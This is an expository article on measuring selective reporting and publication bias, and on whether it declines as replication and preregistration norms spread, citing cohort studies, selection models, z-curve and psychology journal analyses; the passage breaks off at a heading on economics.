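# Does selective reporting of results decline as replication and registration norms develop?

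## What selective reporting is and how a change in it can be measured

Selective reporting is the practice of deciding whether or how to report a result according to what the result shows. Researchers do this when they write up the experiments that worked and drop the rest, and companies do it when they publish only the trials that favour their product. When enough people do it, the published record becomes unrepresentative of the evidence that researchers collected. Treatments look more effective than they are, and later researchers build on effects that may not exist.

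*Extent of publication bias in different categories of research cohorts* (Song, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues, 2009) traces the first suspicion of publication bias to Theodore Sterling, who observed in 1959 that 97% of the studies in four major psychology journals had statistically significant results. A result is conventionally called significant when its p-value is below .05, meaning that data at least as extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. A null result is one that does not reach significance in the expected direction. In 1979 Robert Rosenthal called the accumulation of unpublished studies the "file drawer problem". Publication selectivity is how much more likely a favourable or significant result is to be published than an unfavourable or null one.

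Psychology entered a crisis of confidence in 2011, and since then researchers and journals in many fields have adopted new norms against selective reporting. Some researchers think these norms have reduced selective reporting. Others think research areas correct themselves as they age, with or without new rules, and others think selective reporting persists or changes form. The same question now arises in AI safety, where the companies that build the models report most of the results. Answering it in any field requires measuring selective reporting at two points in time, but the available measures are also affected by other things.

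### Where selection happens

van der Steen, ter Riet and colleagues (2019), in *Causes of reporting bias*, argue from a review of the literature that biased reporting needs a motive and a means together. The motive is a preference for certain findings or a prior belief in them. The means is room to choose, which a loose study design or lax reporting rules provide. Dependence on a sponsor, lack of time and pressure to publish then strengthen one or the other. They concede that the evidence for the scheme is still limited, but it explains why selection can occur at several quite different points between the data and the journal.

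Much selective reporting occurs before anyone writes a paper. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) traced 221 experiments from TESS (Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences), a US programme that runs survey experiments on national samples for researchers chosen by competition. Reviewers had vetted every proposal and the programme required adequate sample sizes, so poor quality could not easily explain why studies went unpublished. Roughly 60% of the studies with strong results were published, compared with 20% of those with null results. For 65% of the null studies, nobody wrote a paper. Among the studies that were written up, the strength of the results was not significantly related to publication.

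Franco and colleagues also received detailed replies from 26 researchers who had not written up their null findings. Fifteen believed that such results had no potential for publication, and nine had given the work a lower priority. Two eventually published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller convenience samples.

A study can also be published with its outcomes changed. A clinical trial normally names a primary outcome, which is the main measure used to judge whether the treatment worked, and some secondary outcomes. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* defines outcome switching to include dropping a registered primary outcome, adding an unregistered one, swapping primary and secondary outcomes, and changing the time of measurement. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a systematic review, found that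 the registered and published primary outcomes differed in a median of 31% of trials, though the figure ranged from 0% to 100% across the studies it covered. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect* found that 130 of 389 trials with a clearly recorded primary outcome had changed at least one, most commonly because the registered outcome was omitted or no longer labelled as primary.

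A switched outcome does not prove selective reporting, though. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found switched outcomes in 23 of 101 trials. The assessors could judge the direction of the change in 16 of the 23, and in six it favoured statistically significant results. None of the 23 articles mentioned the change.

Researchers can also choose the analysis after looking at the data. *Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* lists some of the ways: rerunning an experiment, dropping subjects or conditions, selectively merging data from different experiments, and rounding a p-value down. Trying several analyses, samples or outcomes and reporting those that reach significance is called p-hacking. Five independent tests of an effect that does not exist have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant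 result, compared with 5% for a single test. The real increase is usually smaller because attempts on the same data overlap. P-hacking leaves no unpublished study behind, so counting missing papers does not detect it.

Journals are the last stage at which results can be selected. In *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023) examined submissions to an economics journal and found an excess of barely significant results in the papers as submitted. Reviewers favoured significant results, but editors were more likely to reject marginally significant papers without review, and the review process as a whole changed the distribution of results little. The evidence from medical journals is mixed. Song and colleagues cite one study at *JAMA* in which editors accepted 20.4% of manuscripts with significant results and 15.2% of the others, a difference that chance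 could explain. They also cite an orthopaedics journal where, among 156 manuscripts with strong designs, the acceptance rate was 37% for positive results and 5% for negative ones. Journals can contribute to selective reporting even when their editors are even-handed, because authors who expect a rejection do not submit.

### The norms meant to curb it

Replication means applying the same research design to a new sample to see whether the result recurs. The ideal is old, but large organised projects date from the 2010s. The best known, by the Open Science Collaboration, reported in 2015 that about half of the cognitive psychology findings it repeated, and a quarter of those in social psychology, were significant again. Replication makes a finding that depends on selective reporting more likely to fail in public, though it does not stop anyone from hiding a null result.

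Preregistration is a public, dated record of a study, made before anyone knows its results. Medicine adopted it first. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and from 2005 leading medical journals made registration a condition of publishing a trial. Psychologists and other social scientists took it up mainly in the 2010s. A register lets outsiders count the studies that were never published and compare registered outcomes with published ones. Registration works only if somebody makes that comparison, and *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) notes that selective reporting persists when researchers depart from their registered plans without saying so. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* raises the concern that once preregistration becomes a badge, researchers will pursue the badge without asking whether preregistration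 suits their study.

A pre-analysis plan specifies in advance which outcomes researchers will test and how. Economists and political scientists began to use these plans for experiments in the early 2010s. A registration without a plan may include little detail about the analysis, while a detailed plan leaves less room for p-hacking. Researchers who register a study or write a plan are still not obliged to publish the results.

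A registered report closes that last gap, at least on the journal's side. The journal accepts the article on its question and methods before the results exist, so it cannot reject the article over a null result. The format dates from about 2013. Franco and colleagues discussed this kind of two-stage review, along with plans and registration, and thought that all of them would also need incentives for researchers to write up null findings, because so few of those findings reached a reviewer.

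### Publication odds in an inception cohort

The most direct way to measure selective reporting is to start from a list of studies compiled without regard to publication, then find out what happened to each. Such a list is called an inception cohort, and researchers usually build it from the files of an ethics committee, a funder or a trial registry. After some years, they search the journals, ask the investigators for any unpublished results, and compare publication rates for favourable and unfavourable results.

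The comparison is usually an odds ratio. In the TESS data, about 60 in 100 strong results were published, which gives odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. For null results the odds were 20 to 80, or 0.25, so the odds ratio is 6. Across 12 inception cohorts, most of them medical, Song and colleagues obtained a pooled odds ratio of 2.78. For cohorts that began later in the life of a study, they obtained 1.70 for research already presented at conferences and 1.06, which is indistinguishable from no preference, for manuscripts already submitted to journals. Most of the selection therefore seems to happen before submission. The highest ratio, 5.00, came from trials that companies had submitted to drug regulators, but there were only four such cohorts, and two of them covered only antidepressants.

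A cohort needs the results of unpublished studies, which are hard to get. In the cohorts that Song and colleagues reviewed, between 69% and 92% of investigators answered questions, and those who did not may well have had more to hide. Definitions of a "positive" result varied, and some cohorts relied on words such as "striking" or "important". Sample size and study design can affect both the result and the chance of publication. Song and colleagues add that research on publication bias may itself suffer from it, since many reports on the fate of conference abstracts did not say whether results and publication were related, perhaps because they had found no relationship.

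Measuring non-publication in a cohort also takes years. Schmucker, Schell and colleagues (2014), in *Extent of Non-Publication in Cohorts of Studies Approved by Research Ethics Committees*, pooled 17 projects and estimated that 46% of approved studies were published in a journal. Only 7% to 30% were published within two years of completion. If the follow-up is too short, delayed studies will be mistaken for suppressed ones. Null results may take longer to appear, so this error could exaggerate their suppression in particular.

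The best way to measure a change is to repeat a cohort study with a later cohort from the same source. Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, did this with TESS applicants from October 2012 to January 2018 and found a smaller bias than Franco and colleagues had. The two studies used somewhat different methods. Franco and colleagues searched for the papers and wrote to authors when they found nothing, whereas Moniz and colleagues relied on a survey, with a response rate of 69%, and included applicants whose proposals the programme had declined. Cohort studies of this type do not detect switched outcomes or p-hacking, because a study counts as published however its results were obtained. If researchers stopped hiding null results and began manipulating them until they were significant, the odds ratio would improve even though selective reporting continued.

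### The small-study effect

Where no list of studies exists, analysts have to infer selection from the published results alone. The oldest method uses a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of studies on one question. It starts from each study's standard error, the typical size of its chance error, which shrinks as the sample grows. An estimate is significant when it is about twice its standard error, so a study with a standard error of 0.10 needs an estimate of about 0.20, and one with a standard error of 0.25 needs about 0.49. If the true effect is 0.30, the larger study will usually reach significance, but the smaller one will do so only if chance has inflated its estimate by more than half. If null results go unpublished, the published small studies will therefore report bigger effects than the large ones.

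Analysts look for this pattern in a funnel plot, which plots effect sizes against standard errors, or with Egger's test, a 1997 regression test of the same relationship. Bartoš and Schimmack (2025) observe in *Z-Curve Plot* that most meta-analyses still rely on these two tools despite their known faults.

The method's main weakness is that small studies can have larger effects for reasons other than selective reporting. A small clinical trial may treat patients with a severe form of a disease while a large one includes patients of any severity, and a researcher who expects a large effect has good reason to plan a small sample. The method also needs studies of very different precision, including a few large ones, and some fields have no large studies. The slope of the regression can't be converted directly into a number of missing studies. If the slope flattens over the years, selection could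 have weakened, or small studies could now be recruiting participants more like those in large studies. Tests for a time trend within a single literature have the same ambiguity.

### Selection models

A selection model estimates the relative probability that a null result is published. The simplest version has three unknowns: the average true effect μ, the spread of true effects between studies τ, and a weight ω for null results. Significant results have a weight of 1, so an ω of 0.5 means that a null result is half as likely to appear as a significant one. For a study with standard error *s*, the model gives a published estimate *y* the probability density

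*w* × Normal(*y*; μ, τ² + *s*²) ÷ *I*

where *w* is 1 if the estimate is significant and ω if it is null, and *I* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A computer then searches for the values of μ, τ and ω that fit the published estimates best. In effect, the shape of the bell curve above the significance threshold implies how many results ought to lie below it, and ω comes from the shortfall.

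This method looks for a sudden drop at the threshold, which Bartoš and Schimmack consider better evidence than a lopsided funnel, because differences between small and large studies are unlikely to produce a sharp break at exactly that point. But it relies on assumptions about things that nobody can observe. Schimmack (2026), in *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, simulated a literature that met the assumptions and deleted half of the null results. The model estimated a weight of 0.54, close to the true value of 0.5. He then simulated a literature in which most true effects were small and a few were large, and in which a study's chance of being kept rose gradually with its power. Half of the null results were again missing, but the model estimated a weight of 1.20, which would mean that null results were more likely to be published than significant ones.

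In Schimmack's wider set of simulations, with 100 studies and no false positives, the model detected selection 77% of the time when selection was a clean step at the threshold and 37% of the time when it was gradual. Its confidence intervals contained the true amount of bias only about half the time. Schimmack co-developed a rival method and took his simulation design from an earlier validation of that method, so an independent comparison would be useful. Still, it is not disputed that a test that finds no selection may have lacked the power to detect it.

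### The gap between discovery rates

The rival method, z-curve, compares two percentages. The observed discovery rate is the share of published tests that are significant. The expected discovery rate is the share that would be significant if researchers had published every test. If the observed rate is 70% and the expected rate is only 40%, some null results were left unpublished or converted into significant ones.

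Counting gives the observed rate. For the expected rate, z-curve turns every p-value into a z-score, a measure of distance from zero on which p = .05 corresponds to 1.96, and sets aside everything below that point. It then describes the significant scores as a mixture of bell curves centred on the whole numbers from 0 to 6. Each centre corresponds to a level of statistical power, the probability that a study finds a significant result when the effect is real; a centre of 2 means about 50%. Studies with low power that reach significance tend to do so narrowly, so a pile of scores just above 1.96 points to weak studies, and weak studies must have produced many null results along the way. (Strictly, the expected rate is an average that also covers tests of effects that do not exist.)

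The gap between the observed and expected rates can be large. *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* (2023) found an observed rate of 69.7% in the abstracts of medical articles and an expected rate of 30%. An analysis on Schimmack's website, *Estimating Power, Publication Bias, and the False Discovery Risk of Psychological Science*, used more than a million test statistics from 120 psychology journals between 2010 and 2020 and found an observed rate of 69% and an expected rate of 47%.

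Both figures depend on which results are counted. The medical gap includes selection within articles, because authors choose which results to put in an abstract. The psychology figures come from software that collected test results from the running text, whether or not they concerned the main hypothesis, and minor tests may face less selection than the main result. P-hacking also complicates the estimate, since it can push results just past the significance threshold, where they look like the results of underpowered studies. The estimates are often imprecise as well. In one of Schimmack's simulations, with over 2,000 significant results, z-curve estimated the gap at 13 points, with an interval from −5 to 20. He reports that z-curve's intervals are generally reliable, but *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) shows that the resampling technique behind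 them can fail to achieve the stated coverage.

There is a further difficulty, which matters most for comparisons over time: the gap depends on power as well as on selection.

### The same publication rule at two levels of power

In a hypothetical example, researchers run 1,000 studies, each of a real effect. All the significant results and 20% of the null ones are published. The studies have 35% power in one period and 80% in a later one, perhaps because samples have grown, but the publication rule stays the same.

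| | 35% power | 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Significant results, all published | 350 | 800 |
| Null results | 650 | 200 |
| Null results published | 130 | 40 |
| All published results | 480 | 840 |
| Observed discovery rate | 73% | 95% |
| Expected discovery rate | 35% | 80% |
| Gap | 38 points | 15 points |
| Fragile share of significant p-values | 55% | 26% |
| Average overstatement of the effect in print | 39% | 10% |

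A fragile p-value is a significant one between .01 and .05. With 35% power, the z-scores scatter around 1.58, so most of those above 1.96, the cutoff for significance, are only slightly above it. With 80% power, they scatter around 2.80, and a smaller share of the significant p-values are fragile. The last row assumes that all the studies in a column have the same true effect and the same precision.

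Selective reporting does not change between the two periods, because a null result has a one-in-five chance of publication in both. An inception cohort would show this, with 100% of significant results and 20% of null results published in each period. Someone who tracked the discovery-rate gap or the fragile p-values would wrongly conclude that selective reporting had fallen by half or more. Someone who tracked the share of positive results would wrongly conclude that it had got worse, because that share rises from 73% to 95%.

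The average published effect is much closer to the truth in the later literature because its studies have more statistical power. They produce fewer null results, so hiding the same share of them distorts the literature less. Fragile p-values and discovery rates are among the main signs of reform in psychology, but larger samples could improve both without any change in what researchers choose to report.

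The positive share can also be higher when there is less selection. If the studies with 80% power were all published, null results included, 80% of the literature would be positive, which is more than in the heavily selected literature with 35% power. Schimmack cites work by Daniele Fanelli showing that negative results have become less common over time. That trend alone could reflect more selection, higher power, or researchers getting better at choosing hypotheses.

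One partial remedy is to convert the gap into the weight that a selection model estimates, since, as Schimmack points out, the two carry the same information. With *E* for the expected and *O* for the observed discovery rate, the weight is

ω = [*E* ÷ (1 − *E*)] × [(1 − *O*) ÷ *O*]

and both columns of the table give 0.2, as they should. The medical abstracts give about 0.19. The psychology journals give 0.40, meaning that a null test was about 40% as likely to appear as a significant one. But the conversion is only as good as the expected rate that goes into it. The 95% interval for psychology's expected rate ran from 42% to 53%, and that alone allows a weight anywhere from 0.33 to 0.51, even with a million tests over eleven years. Estimates for single years would be less certain still, so a modest change in selectivity from one year to the next could easily escape notice.

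## The case that new norms have reduced selective reporting

People who hold this view think selective reporting was mainly a response to incentives, and that the incentives have changed. For decades, researchers gained little by writing up null results. They also risked little by adjusting an analysis until it became significant, because hardly anyone repeated their studies. In the 2010s, researchers began to repeat studies in large numbers and to publish the failures. In the Open Science Collaboration's project, only 36% of the 97 originally significant results were significant again. On this view, such failures changed what journals, reviewers and authors reward.

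In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn used simulations and two real experiments to show how easily a researcher with some freedom in collecting, analysing and reporting data can obtain significant evidence for a false hypothesis. They proposed that authors disclose those choices and that reviewers insist on it. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) reported that top journals now routinely published replication attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and that some required authors to disclose all their measures, conditions and exclusions. They also reported that hundreds of researchers were preregistering their studies and that samples had grown enormously. They objected to the name "replication crisis" because they thought the field was finally fixing a problem it had had for decades.

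New norms could reduce selective reporting even if not everyone follows them. Researchers never wrote up most of the null results from the TESS survey experiments, often because they expected journals to reject them. If researchers stop expecting rejection, they may write up more null results even without enforcement. A few prominent editors who accept null results and ask about undisclosed measures could influence many researchers who have never preregistered a study.

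If new norms have reduced selective reporting, null results should have become more likely to be published. This change should have come after the norms did, and it should be largest where the norms are most firmly established.

### Anesthesiology trials before and after mandatory registration

Chong, Imberger and colleagues (2023), in *The relationship between study findings and publication outcome in anesthesia research*, examined whether null results had become more likely to be published. In an earlier review, the group had followed 1,052 randomized trials presented at the annual meetings of the American Society of Anesthesiologists from 2001 to 2004 to see which were published in a journal. It then used the same methods to follow 1,049 trials from the 2010–2016 meetings, well after the registration rule of 2005. The society's archive lists abstracts whether or not the trials are later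 published, so the trials form a cohort, but only from the conference stage onward.

The researchers went through 9,789 abstracts to find the later trials. They counted a trial as positive if the experimental treatment did significantly better on the primary outcome, or if a trial designed to show equivalence succeeded. Where an abstract named no primary outcome, they used the first outcome it reported. They then searched PubMed and Medline for a matching article, allowing about five years for one to appear. In the earlier cohort, 94% of the positive trials and 92% of the null trials that were ever published appeared within five years, so slow publication is unlikely to distort the comparison much. The researchers registered their protocol and set a one-third fall in the odds ratio as the change that would matter.

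| | 2001–2004 | 2010–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive trials: published | 449 | 402 |
| Positive trials: not published | 322 | 351 |
| Null trials: published | 115 | 140 |
| Null trials: not published | 166 | 156 |
| Share of positive trials published | 58% | 53% |
| Share of null trials published | 41% | 47% |
| Odds ratio | 2.01 | 1.28 |

In the first period, the odds of publication were 449 ÷ 322, or 1.39, for positive trials and 115 ÷ 166, or 0.69, for null trials, an odds ratio of 2.01. In the second period, the odds were 1.15 and 0.90, an odds ratio of 1.28. The later odds ratio is 0.63 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.93. The fall in the odds ratio was statistically significant, but it could have been as small as 7% or as large as 57%.

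The gap in publication rates between positive and null trials narrowed from 17 percentage points to 6. The rate for null trials rose by about six points, and the rate for positive trials fell by about five. If positive trials had kept their earlier rate, the odds ratio would have fallen only to 1.55. Neither change is clearly distinguishable from chance on its own. A simple comparison of the proportions gives a p-value of about .12 for the null trials and .06 for the positive ones. A fall in the rate for positive trials can narrow the gap even if no more null results are published. Journals may, for example, have become stricter about positive trials with weak methods. That would still be an improvement, but it would not bring more null results to readers.

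Some selection remained in the later period. The odds ratio of 1.28 was not significantly different from 1, but it rose to 1.34, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.76, after Chong and colleagues adjusted for sample size and the quality of the abstracts. With the same adjustment, the fall between the periods was about a third, and its interval only just excluded no change.

This is still some of the best evidence for the view because it doesn't depend on the distribution of published p-values. Each trial already had its result when the researchers began to follow it. Rising statistical power can make the published literature look less selected even if publication practices haven't changed, but it would not by itself lower this odds ratio.

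It is much less clear that registration caused the fall. The study has no control group, such as studies from the same meetings that the registration rule did not cover, so anything else that changed in medical publishing between the early 2000s and the 2010s could have contributed. Compliance was also poor, with only 21% of the trials from the 2010–2016 meetings registered before they began. Chong and colleagues cite two reviews of leading anesthesiology journals that also found low compliance. In one, 64% of the trials published in 2013 had no prospective registration, and in the other, only 12% of trials had an adequate one. They conclude that high compliance can't explain the decline.

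They suggest that the rule may have worked indirectly, by discouraging people from running small or poor trials. If poor trials get published only when their results are positive, having fewer of them would reduce publication bias, whether or not the remaining trials were registered. The number of trials did fall. The earlier group had found about 263 a year and the later one about 150, and between 2010 and 2016 the number dropped by an average of 14 each year. The researchers had planned to cover four years of meetings but had to add three more to reach their sample size.

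But the abstracts scored about the same for quality in both periods, which is some evidence against this explanation. The score came from a 13-item checklist based on reporting standards, so it may have missed differences in how well the trials were designed. Trials could also have become scarcer because they had become more expensive or because researchers had moved to observational studies.

The cohort also provides little evidence about what happened before the conference. Positive results made up 73% of the trials presented in the first period and 72% in the second. If registration had led researchers to present null results they would once have abandoned, the positive share might have fallen, though it also depends on power and on which treatments researchers chose to test. An abstract with a switched primary outcome would count as positive in either period.

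### A similar change in survey experiments

The TESS experiments provide a second comparison between cohorts, this time in social science. Franco and colleagues covered studies conducted between 2002 and 2012, and Moniz and colleagues covered a later cohort, conducted as open-science norms spread. The published version of the later study, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025), reports that researchers still tended not to write up insignificant results, but that the tendency was "substantially smaller" than in the previous decade. Moniz and colleagues interpret this as a sign that researchers had come to see null results as more important.

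As the norms view would predict, the improvement came from authors, who decide whether a null result is worth writing up. Editors had little bias to reduce. Franco and colleagues had found that, among studies already written up, publication rates for significant and null results differed by only about 5 percentage points, and Moniz and colleagues found that significance made no difference once a paper was submitted.

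Applicants who had abandoned their projects may have been less willing to answer the later study's survey. To check, Moniz and colleagues took a small random sample of studies by non-respondents, analysed the data themselves and searched for publications. The results matched those from the survey. This makes it less likely that non-response created the improvement, although a small sample can't rule it out. The studies in both cohorts were also unusual because they tested explicit hypotheses and many had passed a competitive review. A null result from such a study is easier to defend than one from a small laboratory experiment, so the change may have been smaller elsewhere.

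### Stronger p-values across psychology

Most of psychology has no such cohorts, so evidence about the field as a whole has to come from published results. Bogdan (2025), in *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, used software to extract p-values from the results sections of 240,355 empirical articles published between 2004 and 2024. For each article, he calculated what share of the significant p-values were fragile, meaning between .01 and .05. The average share fell from 32% before the crisis to nearly 26% in 2024, and it fell in every subdiscipline he examined.

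Bogdan checked the measure in several ways. Some authors write only "p < .05" when the exact value is much smaller, so he recalculated p-values from the accompanying test statistics and found a similar trend. He also examined 113 replication attempts and found that an article's share of fragile p-values predicted with 64% accuracy whether its finding would replicate. An earlier analysis of 103 replications, which he cites, also found that 74% of findings with p-values of .005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of weaker ones. He did not preregister his study and describes it as exploratory, but he used a strict significance threshold of .001 by default and released his data and code.

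Sample sizes grew over the same period. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, Bogdan reports that the median sample in social psychology stayed at around 80 to 100 participants for much of 2004–2014 and then rose to about 250. Samples in cognitive, developmental and clinical psychology are 50% to 100% larger than a decade ago. Reported effect sizes have generally shrunk, as would happen if larger samples were producing fewer inflated estimates.

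Bogdan's results on rewards bear most directly on the norms view, which says that journals and colleagues now value different work. Higher-ranked journals used to publish somewhat weaker results than other journals, but now publish slightly stronger ones. A journal near the top of the citation rankings has only about 2% fewer fragile p-values than one near the bottom. Strong results are more closely linked to an article's citations. Among recent articles, those with less than 10% fragile p-values received 22% more citations than those with more than 60%, and this link has grown since the crisis began.

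Universities are an exception to this pattern, because authors at the highest-ranked ones publish articles with more fragile p-values than authors elsewhere, and the gap has barely changed. Bogdan attributes about two-thirds of the gap to what these authors study, such as patients, hormones and behaviour over several days, for which large samples are expensive. The rest could mean that researchers can still build prestigious careers on weak results, but the correlation cannot establish this. The encouraging finding about citations needs the same caution, because strong p-values may be more common in the kinds of research that people cite often.

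Bogdan's fragile share doesn't measure whether null results have become more likely to be published, because it is a percentage of significant results and the dataset includes only articles with at least two of them. P-hacking tends to produce p-values just below .05, so the decline in the share could reflect less p-hacking, but it could also reflect higher power. If all studies had the same power, an increase from about 73% to 80% would reduce the share from 32% to 26% with no change in reporting.

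Real studies vary widely in power, so these figures illustrate how sensitive the measure is but do not estimate the power of psychological research. This variation also affects Bogdan's comparison with studies of 80% power, whose expected fragile share is also 26%. A literature can reach 26% by combining very strong tests with many weak ones. Bogdan found that many articles still report mostly weak results, even though the average has improved.

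### Discovery rates over time

The gap between observed and expected discovery rates is more informative because the observed rate includes published null results. Schimmack's analysis of 120 psychology journals, *Estimating Power, Publication Bias, and the False Discovery Risk of Psychological Science*, estimates both rates for each year. Between 2010 and 2020, the observed rate fell from 72% to 68% and the expected rate rose from 45% to 53%. Most of that increase seems to have come after 2015, which Schimmack considers consistent with a delayed response to the crisis. He describes the changes as "not that impressive" in absolute terms.

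Higher power alone would raise the expected rate, but it would not normally lower the observed rate. The two pairs of rates imply that a null result was about 0.32 times as likely to be published as a significant one in 2010, and about 0.53 times as likely in 2020. This suggests that power rose and selectivity also fell. However, estimates for single years are uncertain, and these include minor tests as well as main ones. If researchers began to report more side analyses and robustness checks, more null results would appear in print even if the reporting of main hypotheses had not changed.

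Differences between disciplines also give some support to the view that new norms have reduced selective reporting. Social psychologists were at the centre of the replication crisis and were overrepresented in the reform movement that followed. Schimmack found large increases in the expected discovery rate in social and personality psychology and none in cognitive psychology, where results had been more replicable to begin with. But social and personality psychologists can also recruit participants cheaply, so they could easily have increased their samples for reasons unrelated to norms.

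### *Psychological Science* before and after its reforms

*Psychological Science*, the leading journal of the Association for Psychological Science, is a useful test because its editors deliberately changed its policies. Eric Eich started the reforms after the replication crisis began, and Stephen Lindsay extended them as editor from 2015 to 2019. For instance, the journal began awarding badges to articles that followed open-science practices.

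In Schimmack's analysis, 77% of the tests the journal published from 2000 to 2006 were significant, compared with an expected rate of 32%. The expected rate was 33% from 2007 to 2016, then rose to 54% from 2017 to 2020. For the first period, the two rates imply that a null result was about 0.14 times as likely to be published as a significant one. Even if the observed rate had stayed at 77%, an expected rate of 54% would raise that ratio to 0.35. The observed rate was gradually declining, so the improvement was probably larger. However, the 95% interval for the early expected rate ran from 21% to 54%, so the early rate could have been as high as the later estimate.

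A later analysis on the same website, Replication Index's *Replicability Report 2023*, covered the journal from 2000 to 2022 and found change in a similar direction. The observed rate fell by about half a percentage point a year. The expected rate declined until about 2010 and then rose, and the report attributes the recovery to Eich's and Lindsay's reforms. The timing is somewhat uncertain because the analysis fitted a quadratic curve, which can change direction only once. It would show a smooth turn around the low point even if the expected rate had stayed flat for years and then jumped after 2015.

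The estimates also differ considerably between analyses. For the full 2000–2022 period, Replication Index gives an observed rate of 71% and an expected rate of 25%, lower than the expected rate the earlier analysis found in any of its three periods. The report mentions changes in the software that extracts the tests. Comparing periods within one analysis is safer than comparing analyses, because the same software processed every year, but the expected rate varies too much between versions to support fine distinctions.

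The estimates also depend on which tests the software counts. When researchers identified the tests of each article's main hypothesis by hand, they found an observed rate of 84% and an expected rate of 34%, compared with 73% and 25% for automatically collected tests from similar years. The hand-coded rates imply that a null result on a main hypothesis was only about a tenth as likely to appear as a significant one. Because the hand-coded tests come from selected years and provide no yearly trend, they cannot establish whether authors became more willing to report that their main hypothesis had failed.

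*False Positive Psychology?*, whose title is almost the same as the 2011 paper's, extends the z-curve analysis of the journal to 2024. It combines automated analysis of all tests with hand-coded main tests from 2003 to 2018. It finds strong selection that has declined since 2015, and attributes the decline to larger samples and higher power. It finds only small effects of preregistration.

The study reports its overall results as a false positive risk, an estimate of how many significant results might come from effects that do not exist. The risk was 15% for all tests, with an interval from 6% to 32%, and 20% for the main tests, with an interval from 7% to 52%. In z-curve work, researchers usually calculate this risk from the expected discovery rate *E* as

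risk = (1 ÷ *E* − 1) × 0.05 ÷ 0.95

By that formula, 15% corresponds to an expected discovery rate of about 26%, and 20% to about 21%. The first figure is close to the 25% in the *Replicability Report*. But both figures describe the whole period, and an average over two decades would show little of a recent improvement.

The small effect of preregistration is a problem for the simplest version of the norms view. If preregistration were the main thing that reduced selective reporting, preregistered articles should show clearly less of it than other articles. Norms might instead work by changing expectations, in which case the journal's reforms could have affected everyone who submitted to it, including those who didn't preregister. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the norms view harder to test because it no longer predicts a difference between people who adopt a practice and those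 who don't.

### Did the norms raise statistical power?

Even if greater statistical power explains most of the improvement in psychology, the norms may still have contributed, because demanding larger samples was one of the reforms. Critics of psychology had complained about low power since the 1960s with little effect. Supporters of the norms view can argue that samples finally grew because failed replications made small studies look unreliable, and editors and reviewers then began asking for larger ones.

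*Increasing Sample Sizes in Psychology over Time*, a preregistered analysis of 3,176 studies from six journals, supports part of this. The median sample grew by about 3% a year from 40 in 1995 to 56.5 in 2006, then by about 6% a year to 122.5 in 2019. Samples were already growing before the crisis, but they grew faster afterwards. Journals with stronger open-science policies published studies with about 43 more participants. Individual studies that used open-science practices did not have significantly larger samples than other studies, which again suggests that journals matter more than the practices each researcher adopts. However, the difference between journals is only a correlation, and journals with strict policies may have attracted the kinds of research that already used large samples.

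Three years of data cannot show when the growth accelerated, but Bogdan's yearly figures show sample sizes starting to rise quickly around 2015. That timing fits both the reforms and the spread of online recruitment services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, which made it far cheaper to find several hundred participants. Bogdan thinks the two are probably connected. Cheap recruitment made large samples possible, and the new norms gave researchers a reason to pay for them. No one has yet separated the two effects.

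Higher statistical power can also reduce the amount of selective reporting without making researchers more willing to report results that go against them. In the earlier hypothetical example, raising power cuts the number of unpublished null studies from 520 to 160, although the publication rule stays the same. This greatly benefits readers who want an accurate literature.

Higher statistical power might also make researchers more willing to write up null results. A null result from 500 participants is evidence that the effect is small or absent, while one from 50 is easy to dismiss because the study was too small. Journals would be easier to persuade to publish the larger study, which would give researchers more reason to write it up. Neither Bogdan's data nor the sample-size study can test this, because neither tracked null results from the laboratory to publication.

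## The case that research areas correct themselves as they age

Supporters of the norms view attribute declines in selective reporting to reforms that reached many fields at about the same time. Others think selective reporting weakens in each research area as the area ages, with or without new rules. If reforms caused the improvement, old and new areas should have improved together in the years after the reforms. If ageing caused it, an area that opened in 1980 should have improved long before one that opened in 2005.

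A research area often begins with a striking finding. At that stage, a researcher who gets a null result is likely to blame her own methods, and a journal has little reason to publish it. Once the finding is well known, a contradictory result is more newsworthy than another confirmation. Theorists then explain the contradictory results, so reviewers can no longer dismiss a result because it has the wrong sign. Samples also tend to grow, which makes null results harder to dismiss.

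### From a striking finding to a contradiction

In the 1990s, the economist Robert Goldfarb described a pattern that became known as the economics research cycle. Journals first publish studies that confirm a new hypothesis. As confirmations become routine, editors become more interested in studies that contradict it. Eventually the published results are so mixed that researchers turn to explaining why they differ.

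In genetics, contradictory results can appear very quickly because a laboratory that already holds patients' DNA samples can use them to check a newly reported link between a gene and a disease. In 2005, John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos reported that extreme results in opposite directions tended to appear early in research on such links. They named the pattern the Proteus phenomenon, after the Greek god who kept changing shape.

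A quick contradiction of a finding shows that journals will publish opposing results, but not that they will publish unremarkable ones. If a large negative effect appears soon after a large positive one, journals may still be choosing results for their size, and studies that found little effect in either direction may go unpublished.

A simpler explanation may also be that early studies are less precise. In *Meta-assessment of bias in science*, Fanelli, Costas and Ioannidis (2017) examined 1,910 meta-analyses from all disciplines and found that early studies reported more extreme effects in both directions, mainly or solely for this reason. Small studies more often produce extreme results by chance, so the finding gives little support to the idea that journals are especially open to controversial results when a topic is new.

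A striking first finding can even prolong selective reporting. Pietschnig, Siegel and colleagues (2019), in *Effect Declines Are Systematic, Strong, and Ubiquitous*, point out that researchers who repeat a study often plan their samples around the published effect. If that effect is twice the true one, a team that plans for 80% power will have about 29%. Most such teams will get null results, which they may leave unpublished or p-hack until the results match the original. On this account, an area may not correct itself until someone runs a much larger study than the literature seems to require.

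### Rival theories in 65 areas of economics

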